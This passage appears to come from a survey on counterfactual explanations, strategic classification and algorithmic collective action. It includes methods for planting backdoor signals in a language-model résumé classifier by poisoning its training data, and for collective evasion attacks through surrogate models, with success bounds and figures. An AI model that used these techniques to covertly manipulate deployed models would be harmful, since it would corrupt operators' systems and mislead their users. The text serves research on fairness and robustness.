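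### Recourse and counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017. They meant the explanations to help people understand a decision, work out what to do next, and contest the decision. They also argued that such explanations satisfy the "right to explanation" in Recital 71 of the EU's data protection regulation.

One explanation may not serve all three purposes. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" gives the applicant nothing to act on, but it may be good grounds for a complaint. Recourse has to leave out age, race and anything else the person can't change. Pawelczyk and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "counterfactual explanation" and "recourse" interchangeably, but a lender that only offers recourse could hide that age decided the case.

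Freiesleben defines a counterfactual to $x$ as the input $c$ that solves

$$\min_{c}\; d(c,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c)\ne f(x),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true if Q holds in the possible world most like ours in which S holds. Lewis admitted that "most like ours" was the weak spot of his theory. The computational version has the same weakness, since the rejected loan applicant got a different answer from each measure of distance.

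Even with a fixed distance measure, several inputs may be equally close. Freiesleben cites psychological research that suggests which of these people would find natural. When people explain events to each other, they tend to imagine changes to things that were recent, exceptional and under someone's control, and they usually describe a better outcome rather than a worse one.

An operator may also stop welcoming changes if its explanations invite false claims, such as the invented pets in Freiesleben's loan example.

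### Is a counterfactual explanation an adversarial example?

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but noted that the two fields measure distance differently and that adversarial examples often describe impossible worlds, with data that could never occur. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift reject both differences as ways to define the distinction, because a poorly chosen distance measure still produces a possible explanation, though perhaps an irrelevant one, and attacks also work with real objects in front of cameras.

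Vorobeychik goes furthest in treating explanations and attacks as the same, since he finds that even the extra requirements on explanations have counterparts in research on attacks.

For Freiesleben, the true label separates them. His adversarial example must satisfy three conditions:

$$d(a,x)<\epsilon,\qquad f(a)\ne f(x),\qquad f(a)\ne y_{\text{true}}(a).$$

A counterfactual has to satisfy only the middle condition, at the smallest possible distance. Freiesleben argues that a definition shouldn't depend on what someone intends to do with the result. An attacker may want realistic inputs because they arouse less suspicion, and a loan applicant may want a counterfactual in order to cheat, so lists of desirable properties can't separate the two concepts.

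Freiesleben's criterion works well for pictures of digits, where people can look at the altered image and say what it shows. It is harder to apply to loans, where the true label is whether the applicant would repay, because there may not yet be an applicant with the altered figures. He accepts that some inputs have no true label because they are unrealistic or experts disagree.

The label may also depend on how the applicant reached those figures. Someone who got a raise and someone who lied about their salary can submit identical forms, but only the applicant who got the raise has become a better risk. Vorobeychik is right that the same calculation finds both kinds of change, but this doesn't make the results equivalent, as Freiesleben correctly argues. For loans, though, how the change came about matters more than the label on the form.

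*Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead uses the size of the change to decide what counts as adversarial. It generates counterfactuals while a model is training and treats the most heavily altered version within a small limit as an adversarial example, which takes almost no extra computation. As a general definition, this would have odd results, since an honest pay rise of a few euros would count as adversarial if the applicant had narrowly missed approval.

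### How similar are the outputs?

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the overlap between methods designed for explanation and methods designed for attack. They used census records from 48,842 people (the Adult dataset), 10,000 COMPAS records and 1,000 German credit applications. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, they used both kinds of method to compute changes that would make the prediction favourable.

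Wachter's explanation method and the attacks DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner all follow the model's gradient. The explanation method C-CHVAE and the "natural adversarial" attack NAE search with a generative model instead, which keeps the result close to realistic data. The table shows how closely each pair agreed on which features to change most, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Explanation method and attack | COMPAS, neural network | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, neural network |
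|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Carlini-Wagner | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Wachter and DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Wachter and NAE | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE and Carlini-Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE and NAE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Pairs of methods that searched in the same way agreed most, even though one method in each pair was meant to explain and the other to attack. A second measure, how often two methods found nearly the same point, gave similar results.

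Some of this agreement comes from the design of the experiment. To make the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the same distance for every method and let the explanation methods change every feature, so the "advice" could include becoming younger. Their proof that C-CHVAE and NAE solve the same problem also assumes that every feature can change. Restricting which features can change would make recourse differ from an attack. The experiment also didn't check whether people with the altered features would repay or avoid reoffending, so it supports Vorobeychik's claim about the algorithms without testing Freiesleben's criterion.

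Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision-makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. A lender does this if its advice leads people to change only what the form records, but not if the advice leads them to become better able to repay, because the model's new answer is then correct.

The overlap causes more trouble with images. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, report that standard gradient-based methods tend to change an image's pixels imperceptibly, so the change explains nothing to a person looking at the image. Freiesleben suggests this happens because training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything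 the model has seen, and the model's predictions on such inputs are unreliable. Tabular data has fewer variables than images, with simpler relationships between them, and explanation methods for tables often add constraints that keep the result near real data.

Goldwasser and Hooker's solution is still a kind of attack, but it alters a compact representation of the image instead of its pixels. Changing this representation produces another plausible picture, so a person can see the change. They tested the method on handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. If someone supplies descriptions of what the images show, the method can also identify which described features changed.

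### Testing for the worst case without an opponent

When researchers first showed in 2013 that tiny changes to an input could mislead neural networks, they weren't working on security. Gilmer and colleagues mention other reasons to study small perturbations, such as understanding what networks learn, improving their accuracy on new data or imitating biological vision.

The norm limit is also easier to justify when there is no opponent. Testing a model on new images requires correct labels, and nobody can label every possible image. But if a picture shows a 7, any picture that differs from it by a small enough amount also shows a 7, so a tester can apply one known label to every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the labelled one. In security, $\epsilon$ is a guess about what an attacker can do, and attackers can ignore it. A tester with no opponent only has to keep $\epsilon$ small enough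 that the label can't change. However, the regions labelled this way cover very little of the input space.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this test as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would also help elsewhere. According to Gilmer and colleagues, that hasn't happened. The best solutions train directly on the test's kind of perturbation and don't seem to withstand other kinds.

The test is also hard to carry out. There is no known efficient way, in general, to find the worst perturbation within a norm limit, so testers use the worst one their search finds. Other researchers later showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their designers had reported. Because the worst perturbation is hard to find, Gilmer and colleagues recommend measures that a tester can estimate by sampling.

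| What the tester wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does the model cope with ordinary variation? | Error rate on images with random noise, shifts or rotations |
| Does it cope with changes nobody planned for? | Error rate on kinds of change deliberately left out of training |
| Can a tiny change ever alter the answer? | Worst error found within a small norm limit |

Random sampling gives an estimate of a model's error rate with a known margin of error. If a model mislabels 200 of 10,000 randomly rotated images, its error rate on such images is about 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. A search for failures that finds none doesn't give such an estimate.

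Networks can master a distortion without becoming more robust in general, which is why it matters to leave some kinds of change out of training. For example, networks trained on the distorted text of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, can read it better than people can. Testing them on the same distortions would be a poor measure of how well they handle blur or glare.

But random tests can miss failures that a search would find. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial dataset on which a search reliably found errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Whether such failures matter depends on whether anyone is looking for them, because an attacker can repeat a rare failure at will. Without an attacker, it happens only as often as the inputs that cause it come up in ordinary use.

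A self-driving car encounters missing and misleading signs even without an attacker. Stop signs blow over, some junctions that should have one don't, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the car has to cope with all of this anyway, so a better sign classifier is only part of the answer. They also say that errors found by optimisation "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". But many defences against small perturbations cause more errors on unaltered data, which is hard to justify if no one is attacking.

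### When the decision-maker expects people to respond

Strategic classification has no malicious attacker either, but its decision-maker does defend. Hardt and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a game in which the decision-maker moves first. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, sets out the usual form. The decision-maker publishes a rule $f$, and each person then changes their features from $x$ to whatever gives the best balance of benefit and cost:

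$$\hat{x}(f)=\arg\max_{x'}\;\big[v\,f(x')-c(x,x')\big],$$

where $v$ is the value of a favourable decision. The decision-maker chooses the rule with this response in mind:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\;l\big(f(\hat{x}(f)),\,y\big).$$

The outer minimisation and the order of moves are again the same as in security, but the inner player is different. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, explain that an adversary always wants a data point to get the wrong label, whereas a strategic person wants the favourable label whether or not it is correct. Qualified people therefore also change their features if the rule would otherwise reject them.

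In Zhang and Conitzer's example, a customer proves her savings with a bank statement. She can move money out of the account before the statement date, but she can't show money she doesn't have. If she is applying for a loan secured on her savings, she will show everything, so the loophole is harmless. If a charity offers a product only to people with low savings, everyone who wants it will hide their money, and the selection becomes meaningless. The effect differs because the favourable label goes to people with high savings in the first case and low savings in the second.

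Hardt and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if the cost of a change is a cost for the new features minus a cost for the old ones. They also proved that no efficient method can do this for costs in general. Their result assumes that everyone faces the same costs and knows the rule, but people usually learn a rule gradually. Self-published romance authors, for example, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations.

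### Who pays when the cutoff rises

Suppose a lender scores its applicants, and those with a true score of at least 10 will repay. Acceptance is worth 2 to every applicant. Each point added to a reported score costs 1 for members of group A and 2 for members of group B, and doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. Assuming applicants go ahead when they would just break even, members of A are willing to add up to 2 points and members of B up to 1.

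If the lender sets the cutoff at 10, members of A with true scores as low as 8 and members of B with true scores as low as 9 can get in. To offset this, the lender raises the cutoff to 12. This screens group A correctly, since only members with true scores of at least 10 can reach the new cutoff. But a member of A with a true score of exactly 10 has to pay 2 to get in, which uses up the whole value of the loan. In group B, an applicant with a true score of 11 can still get in by paying 2. Members of B with true scores from 10 to just under 11 cannot get in, although they would all repay.

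A cutoff of 11 would be exactly right for group B but would accept members of A with true scores from 9 to just under 10. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. Any cutoff worth considering lies between the one that is perfect for one group and the one that is perfect for the other, and the only mistakes it can make are accepting unqualified members of the group with lower costs and rejecting qualified members of the group with higher costs. A lender could avoid both mistakes with a separate cutoff for each group, but decision-makers can rarely use group membership in this way, especially where the law protects it.

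The next table applies three cutoffs to ten applicants, five from each group, with true scores of 8.5, 9.5, 10.5, 11.5 and 12.5 in each group. The last two columns show the average cost of reaching the cutoff for each group's qualified members.

| Cutoff | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Cost to qualified members of A | Cost to qualified members of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 from A, 1 from B | None | 0 | 0 |
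| 11 | 1 from A | None | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 12 | None | 1 from B | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Cutoffs of 11 and 12 are equally accurate, so a lender that counts only its errors has no reason to prefer either. Hu and colleagues prove that such a lender is similarly indifferent when scores are evenly spread, groups are the same size, errors are equally harmful and costs are like these. But the higher cutoff costs the applicants four times as much as the lower one.

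### Social burden and the gap between groups

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost in the last two columns the social burden. It is the average cost that people who deserve a favourable decision would have to pay to get one:

$$\mathcal{B}_{+}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1}c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big].$$

It includes people who would have to give up more than they would gain, such as the member of B with a true score of 10.5, who would have to give up 3 for something worth 2.

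Milli and colleagues prove that a decision-maker must increase this burden on deserving people to do better than the rule it would use if nobody gamed. Their model assumes that looking more likely to deserve the favourable decision always takes effort or money, and that larger improvements take more. Every rule is then equivalent to a cutoff on a person's chance of deserving that decision. The best cutoff without gaming is 50%. Any rule that is more accurate once people respond must have a higher cutoff, which makes it harder for deserving people to qualify.

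Most research on strategic classification recommends the most accurate cutoff, which also imposes the highest burden in the range worth considering. Milli and colleagues argue that the choice within that range should depend on how the classifier is used. After a natural disaster, for instance, the people who deserve aid are the least able to spend effort proving it, but an aid organisation with little money can't ignore false claims, so it might choose a cutoff in the middle.

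The burden can fall unequally for two reasons. One is cost: if every change costs group B $\kappa$ times as much as group A, and deserving members of both groups have the same features, then

$$\mathcal{B}_{+,B}-\mathcal{B}_{+,A}=(\kappa-1)\,\mathcal{B}_{+,A}.$$

In the example $\kappa=2$, so the gap equals A's burden and grows with it. The other reason is that deserving members of one group may start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this in 301,536 US credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Under a simple model in which each extra point is equally hard to gain, raising the cutoff always widened the gap. The study used real scores but assumed how hard they are to raise, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

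Hu and colleagues show that paying part of group B's costs, an obvious remedy, can backfire. Suppose the lender minds wrongful rejections slightly more than wrongful acceptances, and scores are spread evenly, so it chooses a cutoff of 11. If the lender then pays a third of group B's costs, a point costs a member of B 1.33 and each member can afford 1.5 points, so the lender raises the cutoff to 11.5.

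| Applicant's group and true score | Pays before the subsidy | Pays after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| B, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B, 10.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B, 11 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A, 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A, 9.25 | 1.75, and gets in | Can no longer get in |

No applicant gains, and most of those affected lose, including the people receiving the subsidy. The lender accepts half as many unqualified members of A, so it gains overall if this saves more than the subsidy costs. The harm arises because the lender changes its cutoff in response to the subsidy. If it had to keep the cutoff at 11, the subsidy would help group B.

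### When can a rule rely on honest reports?

All this spending on higher scores is wasteful, and a lender might hope to find a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport. Economists have a standard result to this effect, the revelation principle. If people would misreport under a rule $f$, the decision-maker can replace it with

$$f'(x)=\max_{x':\,x\to x'}f(x'),$$

where $x\to x'$ means that someone with features $x$ can pass for $x'$. The new rule gives each person straight away what they would have got by misreporting.

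Zhang and Conitzer show that this works if misreporting is transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Vorobeychik adds that transitivity is also necessary. Hiding documents is transitive, since someone who can leave out one document and then another can leave out both. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) uses this property to show that honest rules do as well as any others when people can only withhold information.

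The invented lender's applicants don't satisfy this condition. A member of A with a true score of 8 can pass for a 10, and a 10 can pass for a 12, but an 8 can't pass for a 12. If the lender accepts a 10 and wants nobody to misreport, it must also accept an 8, who could claim to be a 10. Then it must accept a 6, who could claim to be an 8, and so on. The only rules that give members of A no reason to misreport are those that accept everyone or no one. Any fixed limit on the size of a change, including the norm limits common in security research, causes the same problem.

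Zhang and Conitzer give an even simpler case. Half of all applicants are unqualified and of type 1, and half are qualified and of type 2. Type 1 can pass for type 2, and type 2 can pass for type 3, but type 1 can't pass for type 3. A lender that trains on honest past data will accept type 2, so every type 1 applicant will claim to be type 2, and half of the lender's decisions will be wrong. A lender that accepts only type 3 makes no mistakes, even though everyone it accepts has misreported their type.

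Where honest rules don't work, the decision-maker may be able to check what people report. Vorobeychik describes his work with Estornell and Das in which a decision-maker with a limited budget inspects some reports and penalises people who lied.

### Gaming and real improvement

The lender was right to resist higher scores because they had nothing to do with repayment. Podimata distinguishes causal features, which affect the outcome, from proxies, which only correlate with it. A student who studies more becomes a better candidate, while one who moves to a weaker school to improve her class rank doesn't. Most robustness research assumes that every change affects only proxies.

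If each extra point in the example came from paying off debt and made people more likely to repay, a cutoff of 10 would be correct. Members of A who started at 8 or above and members of B who started at 9 or above would reach it, and all of them would repay their loans. Raising the cutoff to 12 would turn away good borrowers. The groups would still be unequal, because a member of B who started at 8.5 couldn't afford to reach the cutoff, while a member of A with the same starting score could.

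*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) describes cases where the operator should encourage people to change their features. Incentives are aligned if some rule is at least as accurate on the changed features as the best rule is on the original ones. This is likely when people want an accurate prediction more than a favourable one, like a patient who adds a forgotten symptom because she wants the right diagnosis. An operator that trained its model to resist such changes would discard useful information.

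Recourse depends on the same distinction. A lender that advises an applicant to save more needs to know whether saving makes people more likely to repay or is just more common among people who would repay anyway. A model trained to predict repayment can't show which is true, because savings improve its predictions in both cases.

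## Can people change a system's treatment of them from outside?

Recourse works only if the operator explains what to change and keeps its word. An operator may refuse because it profits from the system as it is, doesn't know about the harm, or sees no reason to pay for a remedy. The people affected can still change what they give the system, such as their data, behaviour and queries.

Some gig workers already do this. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) describes the #DeclineNow campaign, in which drivers for the delivery company DoorDash turned down low-paid orders together to make the company's software raise the pay. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) lists similar cases. Uber drivers switched the app off and on again to trigger higher "surge" fares. In a campaign over pay at the grocery service Instacart, customers tipped 22 cents in the app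 and gave cash at the door.

Campaigns like #DeclineNow may need very high participation. Suppose the software offers an order to five nearby drivers and raises the pay only after all five refuse. The chance that all five are members is about 3% if half of all drivers have joined, and 59% if nine in ten have.

### Protective optimization technologies

Kulynych and colleagues call tools that let people change a system's treatment of them from outside protective optimization technologies (POTs). They developed the idea as a criticism of fairness research, which mostly offers methods that the system's operator has to apply. Such methods assume that the operator is willing to act, has the means to do so, and knows what people need.

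They also argue that an algorithm can treat people equally and still cause other harms. A home-rental site could accept guests of every race at the same rate and still push up rents for neighbours who have never used it. A facial recognition system that works equally well on every skin colour still reduces everyone's privacy. Both examples show that fairness measures are incomplete, but a regulator could address both harms. The case for acting from outside is strongest where the operator won't act and nobody can force it to.

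To design a POT, people identify the harm and what the system optimises, then list the inputs they can change and what each change would cost. They predict how the system will respond and search for the cheapest changes that lead to a better result. In symbols, they solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}'}\;\big\{C(\mathbf{x}\to\mathbf{x}'),\;-B(\theta^*)\big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\max_{\theta}U(\mathbf{x}',\theta),$$

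where $\mathbf{x}$ stands for the original inputs, $\mathbf{x}'$ for the altered ones, $C$ for the cost of the changes and $B$ for the benefit to the people affected. The operator still chooses the settings $\theta$ that maximise its own gain, $U$. This is the two-level problem of data poisoning with a different goal. Low cost and high benefit pull against each other, so a designer usually fixes one, for instance by looking for the cheapest change that achieves a given benefit.

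### Keeping through traffic out of a town

The first worked case is Leonia, a New Jersey town near a bridge into New York City. When the highway was busy, the navigation app Waze sent drivers through the town. Leonia briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, which turned out to be illegal.

Kulynych and colleagues instead looked for streets to slow down, for example with speed bumps, stop signs or lower speed limits. Every route through the town has to take at least as long as the highway, because a single fast route would attract the traffic. They treated longer streets as more costly to change and used a standard optimisation program to find the cheapest set of streets to slow down. They repeated this for Lieusaint in France, which has about twice as many road segments.

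| Town | Most time added to any street | Highway speed below which Waze uses the town |
|---|---|---|
| Leonia | None | 31 mph |
| Leonia | 25% | 26 mph |
| Leonia | 75% | 19 mph |
| Lieusaint | None | 16 mph |
| Lieusaint | 75% | 10 mph |

These are calculations from map data, and they assume that Waze always picks the fastest route. Residents would also drive more slowly, especially in Lieusaint, and the cars would probably go through another town. If traffic on the highway stopped completely, no change to the streets would keep drivers out.

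### Taking out loans to correct a credit model

In the second case, a bank's model wrongly rejects people who have little money in their accounts. A group of volunteers takes out loans and repays them, so that the bank's next model learns from their records. The volunteers must choose loans that the current model will approve and submit applications that resemble those of the people they want to help.

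Kulynych and colleagues simulated this with the German credit records, using 800 applications to train the bank's model and 200 to test it. Ten well-chosen loans reduced wrongful rejections in the target group by nine. When other people also took out loans before the bank retrained its model, the reduction was seven. Wrongful rejections of everyone else stayed about the same on average.

However, wrongful approvals rose, sharply so from the seventh loan onwards. The bank would lose money on these, and the borrowers could end up with debts they can't pay. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that drawing poorer people into expensive credit can harm them in the long run. The simulation also assumed that the volunteers could see the bank's training data and retrain its model to test each candidate loan, whereas real volunteers would have to use a surrogate model.

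### How large does a collective have to be?

Ten loans made a difference partly because the bank had only 800 records. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked what share of a platform's data a group must control to change what its model learns. In their main example, members "plant a signal" by adding something distinctive to their records, such as an unusual formatting symbol in a résumé, and giving those records a chosen label. If the model learns the association, it has what security researchers call a backdoor, and anyone who adds the symbol later will get that label.

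Let $\alpha$ be the collective's share of the population, and let $\xi$ be an upper limit on the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal. Success, $S(\alpha)$, is the probability that the trained model gives the chosen label to a random person's record once the signal has been added. The published theorem is

$$S(\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\Delta\cdot\xi-\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

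The number $\Delta$ measures how strongly ordinary records compete with the signal. It is the largest gap between the probability of their most likely label and the probability of the chosen one, so it is at most 1. The number $\epsilon$ measures how far the operator's classifier is from the best possible one, and is unrelated to privacy here. Hardt and colleagues corrected the role of $\epsilon$ in the theorem in a 2024 revision, and later papers state that part differently, but all versions agree when $\epsilon=0$.

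Suppose a platform trains on 25,000 résumés and 100 of them belong to the collective, so $\alpha=0.4\%$. One ordinary résumé in 10,000 already contains the symbol. With $\epsilon=0$ and the worst case of $\Delta=1$,

$$S\ge 1-\frac{0.996}{0.004}\times 0.0001\approx 97.5\%.$$

The subtracted term is the ratio of ordinary résumés with the symbol (about 2.5) to members' résumés (100). The ordinary ones can outweigh the members' only on that small a share of cases. A more common symbol makes the task much harder:

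| Ordinary résumés with the symbol | Guaranteed success with 100 members | Members sufficient for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75.1% | 248 |
| 1 in 100 | None | 2,273 |

Members often can't change their labels. In that case, they can add the symbol only to records that already have the chosen label, which weakens the guarantee. If every kind of record has at least a 10% chance of carrying that label, the guarantee for the same 100 people and the rarest symbol falls from 97.5% to 77.5%.

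Hardt and colleagues tested two strategies on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, where a language model predicted which of ten computing skills each person had. Members inserted a small dash, found in no other résumé, after every 20 words. When they could also change the labels, they controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Without changing labels, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés depending on the skill. With that many, the model reliably included the skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

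The experiments also show where the theory overestimates success. If no one else uses the symbol, then $\xi=0$, and the theorem implies that a collective of any size will succeed completely when the classifier is optimal. In practice, a very small collective gives a real model too few examples to learn from, and Hardt and colleagues found that collectives did worse when the model had trained for less time. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (2024) examines how a collective's success depends on the operator's learning method. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives a lower bound on success that members can calculate from their own original and altered records before they act.

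### Mistakes and rival collectives

Hardt and colleagues assumed that every member follows the instructions. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), Karan, Vincent and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who make mistakes. Members were supposed to insert a certain character every 20 words, but some used the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong place. Wrong characters did more damage than wrong positions.

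Mistakes in the labels did even more harm. With 0.5% of people taking part, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60% when many members of the collective got both the character and the label wrong, but it fell only a little when they got just the character wrong.

A smaller, more careful group could do better than a larger one. A collective of 0.25% with a 10% error rate beat one of 0.5% with a 40% error rate. On 20,000 training résumés, the smaller group would have about 45 correct résumés and the larger about 60, which suggests that the faulty ones did active harm. An organiser may therefore gain more from checking members' work than from recruiting.

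Several collectives may also act on the same model. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the theorem to this case. With an optimal classifier, collective $c$ has the guarantee

$$S_c\ge 1-\xi_c\,\Delta_c\,\frac{1-\bar\alpha}{\alpha_c}-\xi\,\frac{\bar\alpha-\alpha_c-\beta_c}{\alpha_c}.$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the total share of all collectives, $\beta_c$ is the share of the others that want the same label, and $\xi$ is now a limit on how often one collective's altered records contain another's signal. The last term is the penalty for competition.

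Suppose two collectives have 100 résumés each and both use the rarest symbol from the table. If they want the same label, the penalty is zero and each has a guarantee of 97.5%. If they want different labels, the penalty is 1 and neither has any guarantee. If they instead use different symbols that overlap in a tenth of cases, each has a guarantee of about 87.5%.

Choosing different symbols may not keep collectives from interfering with each other in practice. Karan and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which two collectives ruined each other's results even though they used different symbols and different target labels. They suggest that the model may have treated the two symbols as similar.

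### Relabelling data to remove a bias

A collective can also try to make a model ignore something, such as a sign of group membership. In the "erasure" strategy of Hardt and colleagues, members keep their features and change their labels. Each member takes the most common label among people whose features match theirs when the unwanted information is ignored. For example, if women with a certain work history are usually labelled "junior" but most people with that history are labelled "senior", the women in the collective would label themselves "senior".

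According to Bhange and colleagues, Ben-Dov and colleagues (2025) applied this strategy to fairness. Only minority members take part, relabeling their own data to approximate counterfactual fairness, under which a system would make the same decision about a person if they belonged to another group.

Erasing a signal can take far more people than planting one. If $\tau$ is the average amount by which the unwanted information changes the probabilities of the labels, the guarantee with an optimal classifier is

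$$S(\alpha)\ge 1-\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau.$$

With $\tau=0.05$, a collective needs half of the population for a guarantee of 90%, while one with 20% has a guarantee of 60%. These figures are only a rough guide for a minority group, because the theorem assumes that members are a random sample of everyone.

People can change their labels where they describe their own skills or rate content, but borrowers can't relabel a default as a repayment. Members of a group that relabels together also need to know how labels are distributed among other people, which they can estimate only by pooling their data.

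### When privacy protection weakens a collective

Differentially private training works against collectives. A collective needs its records to push the model in an unusual direction, and the limits and noise in DP-SGD weaken that push. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, measure success as closeness to the model the collective wants, so that zero is perfect. For a collective that can adapt its data at every step, they prove that with high probability

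$$S_T\;\ge\;-(1-\eta B)^T\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert\;-\;\frac{\sigma C}{b}\,\Gamma_T K.$$

The first term is the part of the distance between the starting model $\theta_0$ and the target $\theta^*$ that remains after $T$ steps of size $\eta$. $B$ grows with the collective's size. If each step closes 1% of the remaining distance, 13% of the original distance is left after 200 steps. If a collective twice as large closes 2% per step, less than 2% is left.

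The second term is the penalty for privacy, which grows with the noise level $\sigma$. In this term, $C$ limits each record's influence, $b$ is the smallest number of records used in a step, $\Gamma_T$ describes how noise builds up, and $K$ limits the size of the random noise. More training doesn't remove the penalty, but a larger collective reduces it. Raising $C$ lets through more of the collective's signal but also more noise.

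Solanki and colleagues trained models on résumés, handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and bank marketing records, with privacy budgets from 1 to 15. On all four datasets, stronger privacy meant that a collective had to be larger to achieve near-complete success. It also made the operator's model less accurate, which is a drawback of using privacy to block collectives.

The formal guarantee of differential privacy doesn't rule out collective action. It weakens when several records change together, as with the five relatives who carry the same gene. With a privacy budget of $\epsilon$, 100 people acting together can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{100\epsilon}$, which is no real restriction. The obstacles are the noise and the limits on each record's influence, and enough members can overcome them.

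Members of a collective may still want some privacy protection, since a model that responds strongly to their data may also reveal who they are. This protection won't hide them from the operator, which already has their records. Solanki and colleagues warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for resisting collectives, but they found no specific evidence that any has done so.

### Correcting a finished model

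Planting or erasing a signal works only if the operator trains on the members' data. Bhange and colleagues developed a method that users can apply together to a model that is already trained. Their example is a photo-sharing site whose classifier mistags some users' pictures more often than others', so fewer people find them.

1. They send public images to the classifier and record the probabilities it returns. Each member uses part of their own query allowance.
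2. They train five surrogate models on these answers and average the results. The aim is to copy the classifier, including its mistakes.
3. For each badly served class $y$, they compute one perturbation $\delta_y$ that makes the surrogates more likely to answer $y$.
4. A member with a picture of that class adds $\delta_y$ to it before uploading it.

Step 3 solves

$$\delta_y=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\;l\big(f_{\text{surrogate}}(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

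where the average is over public images that the collective has assigned to class $y$. This is a universal targeted evasion attack in which the target is the correct answer. On the CIFAR photographs, each pixel value could change by about 8 out of 255.

The main test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Bhange and colleagues took 1,000 test images from the classes the classifier handled worst and treated each as one user's picture. They compared the collective with users who each attack the classifier alone, using either SimBA, a simple method, or Square Attack, a more efficient one.

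| Method used alone | Query limit per user | Accuracy alone | Total queries alone | Collective's accuracy | Pooled queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 100 | 55.1% | 92,000 | 57.1% | 500 |
| SimBA | 2,500 | 82.2% | 1,509,000 | 82.3% | 14,300 |
| SimBA | 8,000 | 97.9% | 2,304,000 | 83.0% | 22,000 |
| Square Attack | 100 | 79.4% | 74,000 | 81.7% | 8,300 |
| Square Attack | 500 | 84.4% | 271,000 | 83.3% | 18,600 |

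At its best, the collective reached about 83% with 22,000 pooled queries, or 23,000 counting one upload for each of the 1,000 users. Users acting alone with SimBA reached 97.9% but needed about 100 times as many queries. They did better because each computed a perturbation for a particular picture, while the collective used the same perturbation for a whole class.

The reduction in queries depends heavily on which method the collective is compared with. The collective used between a ninth and a fifteenth as many queries as Square Attack for similar accuracy. But a user acting alone could reach about 79% accuracy with Square Attack, using an average of 74 queries. Pooling is most useful where the operator sets strict query limits or where many people share the same problem.

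Members must know the true class of their own picture, which is easy for someone who has photographed an otter. Accuracy improves because they add that class to the picture in a form the classifier can use, not because the classifier gets better at recognizing what was photographed. When Bhange and colleagues added a perturbation to a blank white image, the classifier's confidence in the target class increased.

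The method also assumes that the model doesn't change. If the operator replaces it, the collective may have to start again. The test also favoured the collective because the classifier returned full probabilities and the collective's images came from the same collection as the operator's training data. But the surrogates didn't have to be very accurate. On CIFAR-100 they agreed with the classifier at most 42% of the time, and a small surrogate worked nearly as well against larger models.

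A related method hides which group people belong to instead of supplying the right answer. Bhange and colleagues describe fairness-aware adversarial perturbation, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. It trains one network to alter inputs to a deployed model and another to detect a protected attribute, so that the model's predictions can no longer depend on that attribute. It resembles the minimax filter, but the deployed model doesn't change. Wang and colleagues intended it to reduce bias in deployed models, while the collective's method needs only ordinary query access.

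### Who else is affected, and who joins?

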